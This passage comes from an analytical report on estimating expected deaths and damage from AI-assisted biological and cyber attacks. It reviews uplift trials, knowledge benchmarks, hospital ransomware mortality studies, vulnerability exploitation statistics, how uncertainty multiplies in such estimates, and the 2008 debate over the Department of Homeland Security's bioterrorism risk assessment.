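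Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about the number of attempts less than uncertainty about other parameters, though governments may hold private information that would help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also uses an expected-harm formula, but for biological attacks it develops only the probability of success and assigns no values to the number of attacks or the casualties from each. This avoids guessing how many people want to cause an epidemic, but it produces no estimate of expected casualties.

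## What do experiments on AI assistance add to the biological estimates?

Righetti's model depends on the share of people who could make a known virus and on how much AI would raise that share. Letting people try would be unsafe, so researchers run tests that resemble the real task. Some researchers ask AI models questions about biology. Others have people write plans, with or without AI, and specialists grade the plans. In a few studies, novices do harmless laboratory work that requires related skills.

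Getting from any of these tests to an estimate of deaths takes several inferences. An AI model that answers hard questions may not help someone who doesn't know what to ask. A better plan may not lead to better laboratory work, and someone who succeeds in a fully stocked laboratory may fail without one. Even with a reliable figure for the share of capable people, an analyst would have to multiply it by the threat model's other five parameters.

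The reasoning from these experiments to casualty estimates is weakest at two steps. First, several planning trials have found that AI helps, but the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, so a better plan is poor evidence of better laboratory work. Second, none of these experiments measures how many of the people who became capable of an attack would carry one out.

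### Knowledge tests

Models now do better than specialists on some written tests. On a virology troubleshooting test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 percent.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that a low score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. Written questions leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)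 describes a simulated laboratory where the model carries out the work itself. These tests still measure what a model can do alone rather than what a person can do with its help.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered sets of biology questions with or without AI. AI raised their adjusted accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to be an odds ratio; the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On one set of long-form virology questions, the two groups did about equally well.

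### Planning trials with models from 2026

In the most recent trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), ten novices planned with a new model called Beam and ten with an existing one, Kimi K3. The Kimi group's average score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero, so two people account for the Kimi group's entire average. The trial tests what Beam would add beyond a model that people can already use, and it does not show how much either model adds to the internet alone.

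Anthropic's trials from the spring of 2026 involved trained biologists. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with doctoral-level training, but no experience in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
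|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But no one produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Factors other than the model also affected the averages. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread the work over four days instead of three, or because the groups differed in skill. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the results may reflect the model's ability more than its users'.

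In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Five teams of three attempted a similar exercise with Mythos 5 and reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

A more striking result for Mythos 5 came from an exercise in protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in the subject, each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, if the ranking were random, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. All six teams had AI, so the exercise has no baseline for work without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken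 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but nobody tested that estimate.

### A statistical test for uplift

These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The largest planning trial comes from Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with limited training, 139 of them for the biology part. Some planned without AI, some used it from the start, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. At least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan without knowing whether AI had helped.

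For the researchers to count an improvement as "material uplift", it had to be statistically significant on at least one measure of quality, after correction for the number of measures, and equal to at least a tenth of that measure's range. It also had to appear both in plans written with AI from the start and in plans revised with it. The biology plans did not meet this standard, but plans in one of the other three weapon categories did. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after the company added safeguards.

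Setting the rule in advance stops a company from choosing a favourable measure later. But a rule with so many conditions produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and a miss is usually the worse error in a safety test. The requirement that a gain equal a tenth of the range is especially hard to meet when the baseline is low. If graders put a plan's chance of success at 2 percent without AI and 8 percent with it, the chance has quadrupled, but the gain of six percentage points is too small to count. The biology result therefore does not show that the model gave no help.

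The earlier planning trials are now mostly of historical interest. RAND's 2024 study, with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference in the quality of plans. OpenAI's study that year, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, found small gains that were not significant. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported a clearer effect. In its trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

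### Why a plan's score is not a success rate

A protocol with two critical failures scores better than one with six, but under the rubric both would fail if someone followed them exactly. A drop in the average number of critical failures from 5.6 to 4.3 therefore doesn't translate into any particular increase in the probability of success. A person might notice a mistake and correct it, which would make the chance of success higher than zero, but the trials don't measure how often this happens.

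A perfect score would not solve the problem either. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and its execution, because the work is difficult even for experts. Gupta and colleagues asked their graders to estimate the probability of success, but they acknowledge that these estimates are also opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

Righetti's model also has no parameter that better planning would change. The planning trials are therefore best used to compare AI models and to detect a change early. The best evidence on the share of people who could do the work comes from laboratories.

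### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the main laboratory trial, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five harmless tasks without human guidance. The models had their safety filters switched off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

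The main outcome was completion of a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without. The researchers had expected far more successes:

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Other outcomes favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On one task, 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but that was one of many comparisons.

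People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice did not.

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups, one with an AI reasoning model and one with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and found no sign of uplift. All eight participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, though the procedures were fairly basic.

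### What the null result excludes

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had limited power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI tripled them.

The trial is better at excluding large effects. A standard 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's ten-point threshold on these tasks. However, his threshold was for science graduates with three months, and most of the trial's participants were undergraduates with eight weeks.

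The interval for relative success, however, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the same data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Expected deaths depend on the relative change in success, so a trial can rule out a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate without ruling out a substantial increase in expected deaths.

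These findings apply only to the models participants used, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available for just the last two weeks. Whether newer models would do better depends partly on why the AI group failed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices before the hands-on work began. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a workable approach in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 41 percent of the 29 but only 21 percent of the 56. The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

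The trial's result will become outdated as models improve if the models' errors held people back, but it will stay relevant for longer if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill. The reanalysis makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the 29 may have been more capable, and so better both at spotting bad advice and at the work that followed. It would also help to know how many people in the internet group made the same wrong choices.

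Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection. Hall reports some evidence against this view in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. However, those researchers are professionals, who have less to learn than novices. A new trial with 2026 models would be far more informative than either argument.

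### From a trial to a parameter

Even a precise result would not translate directly into the share of people able to make a virus. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and its participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the observed success rates are too high as estimates for someone working alone. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might become better at using AI. Nobody knows how far these differences offset each other, so the internet group's 6.6 percent does not measure the figure that Righetti assumed to be 1 percent for science graduates.

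The trial also can't test his assumption about how quickly would-be attackers give up. Participants received hourly pay and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. If AI helps mainly by getting people through the discouraging early steps, its effect on unpaid people working alone could be larger than the completion rates suggest. The AI group's lead on intermediate steps is consistent with this but is weak evidence about people who are free to quit.

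Forecasters expect the risk to rise much less than laboratory success. According to Parry and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A smaller rise in risk is reasonable if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled, or if many newly capable people would never attempt an attack. It is still a judgement that no trial could check. Righetti's figures imply a similar gap, since the number of capable people in his model rises by more than the probability of an epidemic. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.

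### Setting a baseline

Uplift figures from different studies often can't be compared because the baselines differ. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's baseline was what people could do with the tools of 2023. Gupta and colleagues used a search engine as the baseline, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* used another AI model. As people use AI for more of their searches, an "internet only" baseline describes fewer real attackers. A company that compares its model with a rival's can find little uplift even if both models have greatly increased the risk since 2023.

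The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports similar problems raised at a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. A credible baseline is difficult to set because biological data are uncertain, results vary with local conditions, and the role of tacit knowledge is hard to quantify. Testing is also slow. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Active Site's trial was faster, but it still took six months to publish and is now more than a year old.

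Companies' reports have been hard for outsiders to check. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies in 2025 and found no published biological evaluations from four of them. The other four often withheld their scoring rules. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the danger level at five times the internet group's score, but that group scored 25 percent, so the model would have needed 125 percent. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

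A company can reasonably keep dangerous details secret, but the range of a scale is not dangerous information. Ho and Berg also note that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Later reports are better in some respects. Anthropic now gives the number of critical failures it checks for, and Gupta and colleagues published their full decision rule.

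### Acting before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections without proof that the model was dangerous, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, even though they considered the evaluations weak evidence that AI could enable amateurs. These views are compatible because a company that waits for a conclusive trial may release several more models before the results arrive, and by then people may have downloaded or stolen a model it cannot take back. If the protections turn out to be unnecessary, the company will mainly have spent money and blocked some legitimate research.

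A company that adds safeguards early also has less reason to pay for a trial large enough to measure how much a model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip uplift trials for models that are not its most capable, and that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once protections are in place. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, since the decision would be the same either way, but estimating expected deaths requires knowing the size of the uplift.

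## Why are cyberattacks counted in dollars and rarely in deaths?

Analysts of cyberattacks usually count in dollars from the start, because most attackers are after money and their victims can add up ransoms, repairs and lost sales. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti's biological model, by contrast, produces a number of deaths, which he then converts into dollars.

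Deaths are much harder to count than financial losses. Malicious software kills people only indirectly, for example when a hospital loses access to its records and a patient gets the right treatment too late. Many such patients were already seriously ill, so a doctor can rarely say that a particular patient would otherwise have lived. Researchers have to compare the number of deaths across many patients and attacks with the number they would have expected.

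Calculating a cost per casualty would also require figures for the attackers' spending, which criminals don't publish. Even with those figures, the result would be hard to interpret for ransomware gangs, which lock organisations out of their computer systems and demand payment to restore access. These gangs expect to make a profit, so subtracting ransoms from expenses would often give a negative cost per death. Ignoring the ransoms would attribute a gang's whole budget to deaths it did not set out to cause.

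### Deaths in hospitals

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals turn some people away during an attack, and the patients admitted then may differ from the usual ones in ways that affect their chances of survival.

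The researchers could not simply compare these patients with earlier ones, because people still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stays have already ended. Even at matched hospitals that were not attacked, patients still there on the chosen date were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than earlier patients, before adjusting for age or illness. Neprash and colleagues therefore measured this gap at both attacked and comparison hospitals, and attributed only the difference between the two gaps to the attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the gaps would have been the same without the attack, which is plausible here because hospitals don't know when an attack is coming and nothing the researchers measured about a hospital's previous week predicted the timing.

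They used two comparison groups. The ranges below are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison group | Rise in deaths in hospital (percentage points) | Range | Without the two largest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 1.15 |
| Hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.26 |

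About 3.7 percent of patients in the samples died in hospital, so these are relative increases of 34 to 38 percent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first row is compatible with 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and that estimate is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if the two largest attacks are excluded.

An earlier draft of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, reported a smaller rise of 0.77 points for the first comparison. The published version uses a narrower group of comparison hospitals, chosen to resemble the attacked ones, which may explain part of the difference. The draft reported no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon afterwards anyway, in which case the attacks hastened deaths more than they added to them.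 But the 30-day window also includes many unrelated deaths, which make a small effect harder to detect.

In a 2023 draft, the same researchers estimated that ransomware had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which absorbed most of the displaced patients. But their estimate for the nearest hospitals is too imprecise to rule out a rise of almost one percentage point.

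Deaths linked to data breaches can be hard to attribute to an attacker. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found as many as 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks each year after hospitals suffered data breaches. Patients with suspected heart attacks at those hospitals waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the researchers linked the delay to changes the hospitals made in response to the breach. McGlave and colleagues point out that official lists of breaches include misplaced laptops, so some of the extra deaths may have followed a breach that involved no attacker.

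Officials have linked very few individual deaths to cyberattacks. In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, so an ambulance took a woman to a more distant hospital. She died, and prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation but dropped it for lack of evidence that the delay had caused her death. In June 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during a 2024 ransomware attack on the company that processed its blood tests. A long wait for a test result was one of several contributing factors. Counting only officially confirmed deaths would give a total close to zero, while the statistical studies suggest dozens or more.

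A dollar total that leaves out deaths can greatly understate the harm of a cyberattack. McGlave and colleagues calculate that an attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so a single death would count for more than nine times that loss.

### From test scores to damage

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI, chose dollars for simplicity. They took baseline values for the four factors (actors, attempts, probability of success and damage) from security companies, government agencies, police and the press. Failed attempts are especially hard to count from these sources because criminals reveal little beyond their successes and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

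The researchers estimated what AI adds by tying each factor to one of two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. An expert is told the hardest task a hypothetical AI system can complete, then estimates how well attackers would do with its help. Repeating the question with harder tasks produces a scale for converting test scores into risk.

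A smaller study had tried this on one stage of one scenario. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to produce and deploy working malware. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 percent. The experts raised it to 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and to 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the task.

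For the larger study, the team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each person. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the answers with the others, and then revised them. Because this process takes weeks or months, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five specialists with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

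The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Righetti also used. Each run takes all its values from one expert, because someone who expects AI to attract many more criminals may also expect each attack to do more damage. Drawing the two numbers from different experts would make the total look more certain than it is.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete all the tests' tasks. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

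Part of the fall seems to be an artefact. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the baseline ranges, which can lower the average even when the expert predicts no change. For example, if a baseline is most likely 10 but could be as high as 100, its average is well above 10. If a simulated expert answers "10, and certainly between 8 and 12", the average drops to about 10. This narrowing could also have hidden some uplift in the other scenarios.

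The largest increase with 2025 models came in the scenario where amateurs send fraudulent messages. The simulated experts reasoned, sensibly, that AI writes convincing personal emails. But the researchers acknowledge that neither test measures persuasion, so this increase depends mostly on the estimators' general beliefs about AI and little on the test scores that were supposed to anchor it.

### Can a language model stand in for an expert?

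Humans and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by no more than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70 percent. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if the simulated figures for actors, attempts and damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be 37 times lower even with identical probabilities. The two groups' actual estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

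Two people's estimates of a probability can differ only so much because probabilities cannot exceed one, but there is no similar limit on guesses about how many new criminals AI will attract. The human estimates were also very lopsided. Their average was above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a few extremely high draws account for much of the gap.

The human figures are not necessarily correct. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate however difficult the task was. The simulated experts also made errors, sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI that could complete a harder task, although their instructions specified that it could do all the easier ones too.

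The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model given different descriptions. That model had also set the Cybench score that defined the best current AI, so it was in effect estimating how useful it would be to criminals. Simulated experts can fill in thousands of values with little effort and help find the ones that matter most. Their estimates of totals need checking against human judgement in more than one scenario, and preferably against what attackers later do. The researchers' advice not to base decisions on the exact numbers seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

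### A price per flaw is not a price per harm

AI companies and researchers sometimes report the cost of using a model to find a software flaw or complete a hacking test. These figures resemble the unit prices in the accounting identity, but they are even less directly tied to harm. Completing a test harms nobody, and a flaw does damage only if an attacker learns of it, finds a system that still has it, gets in, and does something costly there.

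Suppose a company spends $100,000 on computing and finds 100 genuine flaws, or $1,000 per flaw. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4 percent of such flaws, dividing $1,000 by 0.014 gives about $71,000 per exploited flaw. That figure covers only the company's search, which it may have done to fix the flaws, and excludes the attackers' own costs, so it isn't the cost of exploiting a flaw.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

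If more flaws are published, the number exploited can rise even when the share exploited stays constant or falls. If 1.4 percent holds for everything published by mid-November, attackers have begun exploiting about 1,400 flaws this year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the last six months of that period, published flaws rose 45 percent and newly exploited ones rose 10 percent.

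Other counts show faster growth. In a comparison by Cisco's security researchers, published flaws rose 105 percent in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Lists of exploited flaws differ greatly in coverage. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy computers, and only 12 of them were on the government's list.

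The ratio is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, shows the counts of published and exploited flaws but not their ratio. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, so the number published would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found more. The two counts also largely cover different flaws. About 30 percent of the flaws that attackers first exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, so those that AI found this summer may not appear in the exploitation figures until 2027 or later.

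VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. The company concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit such flaws than others. But 14 cases is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only flaws that their finders reported. Criminals who find a flaw with AI have a strong reason to keep it secret, so the sample is weak evidence of how much AI helps them.

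Even a complete list of exploited flaws would not measure harm, because a flaw that attackers used once against an abandoned website would count the same as one they used to shut down a chain of hospitals. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore advises security teams to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, which of their systems are exposed, and what an attack would do to the business.

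### Defenders use the same tools

A tool that finds software flaws is as useful to a software company as to a criminal, whereas drones and viruses are of little use to the people they threaten. VulnCheck thinks that giving defenders access to the most advanced models is, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers. But it also considers AI-assisted discovery overhyped so far, citing in part the stalled public record of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic uses AI to find flaws and report them to developers. By VulnCheck's mid-2026 count, Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, of which 126 had become published flaws and attackers had exploited one. By 9 November, the published total had reached 442, according to Cornelißen.

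Attackers have had no chance to read about most of the 23,019 findings, so the one exploited flaw among them doesn't give an exploitation rate. The gap between findings and published flaws is more informative. AI has sped up discovery much more than the work that has to follow, which is confirming each finding, writing a fix and distributing it. VulnCheck also noted that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own deadline for disclosure. VulnCheck's business depends on customers wanting exploitation data rather than raw counts, but others can easily check whether a deadline was missed.

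Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady at around 200 per half-year, so the shorter median does not reflect a rush to attack every new flaw. Customers still have far more fixes to install. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June. Hinton reports that attackers had exploited one of the October flaws.

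Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would favour defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed. But new software will bring new flaws, and VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products alone.

Murray and colleagues forecast more successful attacks, assuming that defences do not improve. Their results are best read as AI's effect on the attacking side. The net effect, after counting better defences, could be much smaller or even negative, and will probably vary between victims. A large software company can find and repair flaws in its own code within days, but McGlave and colleagues note that hospitals may be slow to update older software. Financial losses could therefore start to fall well before deaths in hospitals do.

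## How far can estimates of rare attacks be trusted?

Righetti estimates expected harm by multiplying several uncertain numbers, as do Murray and colleagues. The product is more uncertain than any single input, and how much more depends on whether the errors in the inputs are related.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors and is 90 percent sure that the true value of each is within a factor of 3 of the best guess. For a best guess of 10, that range is about 3.3 to 30. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

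If all five estimates were three times too low, the product would be 243 times too low. That is very unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the exponent is √5 instead of 5:

3^√5 ≈ 12

An analyst whose best guess for the product is 100 can therefore be 90 percent sure only that the true value is between about 9 and 1,170. Righetti's range for annual deaths with AI assistance, 1,200 to 305,000, is somewhat wider in relative terms.

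The 100 is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is about 305:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 3, where σ = √5 × ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 1.49

σ is the standard deviation of the product's logarithm. In a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The mean is higher than the median of 100 because the true value could be more than 1,000 above the median but cannot be more than 100 below it. The highest 5 percent of possible values contribute about 44 percent of the mean.

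One headline could therefore give the median, 100, and another the mean, 305, from the same calculation. The mean is the right figure for cost-benefit analysis, since it counts rare, enormous outcomes in proportion to their probability. But it depends heavily on the outcomes analysts know least about, and it rises as they become less certain. If the analyst knew each factor only to within a factor of 5, the median would still be 100, but the mean would be about 1,100. A reader who saw only the two means would think the danger had more than tripled.

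Correlated errors make all of this worse:

| Correlation between any two errors | 90 percent range, either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 70 | 28 |
| 1 | Factor of 243 | 264 |

Errors are correlated when one belief influences several inputs. Someone who overrates AI's usefulness to attackers may overestimate both how many people will try and how many will succeed. The most extreme figures in the table are unrealistic for attack models because some of the factors are probabilities, which cannot exceed one. But even a correlation of 0.2, which would be hard to notice, more than doubles the uncertainty.

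### Can an attack have a probability?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for hazards such as reactor accidents. Analysts draw an event tree, a branching diagram that starts with a terrorist's decision to attack and ends with the resulting harm. Specialists assign a probability to each branch, and the analysts multiply the probabilities along each path.

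The department asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review this work. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists, who, unlike storms, study defences and choose accordingly. One chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objected that the department had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. The reviewers wanted analysts to specify what attackers want and can afford, and then calculate what they would choose, so that the probability of a choice would be, in the words of their draft, "an output of analysis, not an input".

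Five of the reviewers restated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that the method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because analysts would have multiplied the deaths by several small probabilities. This argument is unconvincing as it stands, because any particular combination of target and method was improbable beforehand, and the total risk is the sum over all combinations.

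The objection works better as a point about the correlation between how harmful an option is and how likely an attacker is to choose it. Suppose an attacker has ten options, of which one would cause 1,000 units of harm and the others 10 each. If the attacker chooses at random, the expected harm is 109 units. If the attacker knows which option is worst and wants to cause the most harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units.

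In its reply, *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), the Department of Homeland Security disputed that its analysts had ignored any of this. It said the specialists had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they chose their probabilities. The department also thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when even the American government cannot always predict that.

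Aum Shinrikyo's failures support the department's position. The reviewers cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that the group wants to maximise damage, but its preference for weapons that do not spread from person to person suggests that it has other aims too. The reviewers accepted that their approach was conservative. A model in which attackers always make the most harmful choice is useful for testing defences, but it will usually overstate expected harm.

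The argument resumed in the journal Risk Analysis in 2010, when Barry Ezell, who had helped write a technical note for the department's reply, and four co-authors defended the method. They argued that every probability reflects what the analyst currently knows, so a probability of attack is not fundamentally different from a probability of equipment failure. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk".

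Gerald Brown, one of the National Academies' reviewers, and the risk analyst Tony Cox point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an attacker who reads a ranking of likely attacks might avoid those at the top because the defender has prepared for them. Publishing the ranking would then make it wrong. Another attacker might choose whatever the ranking put at the top, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

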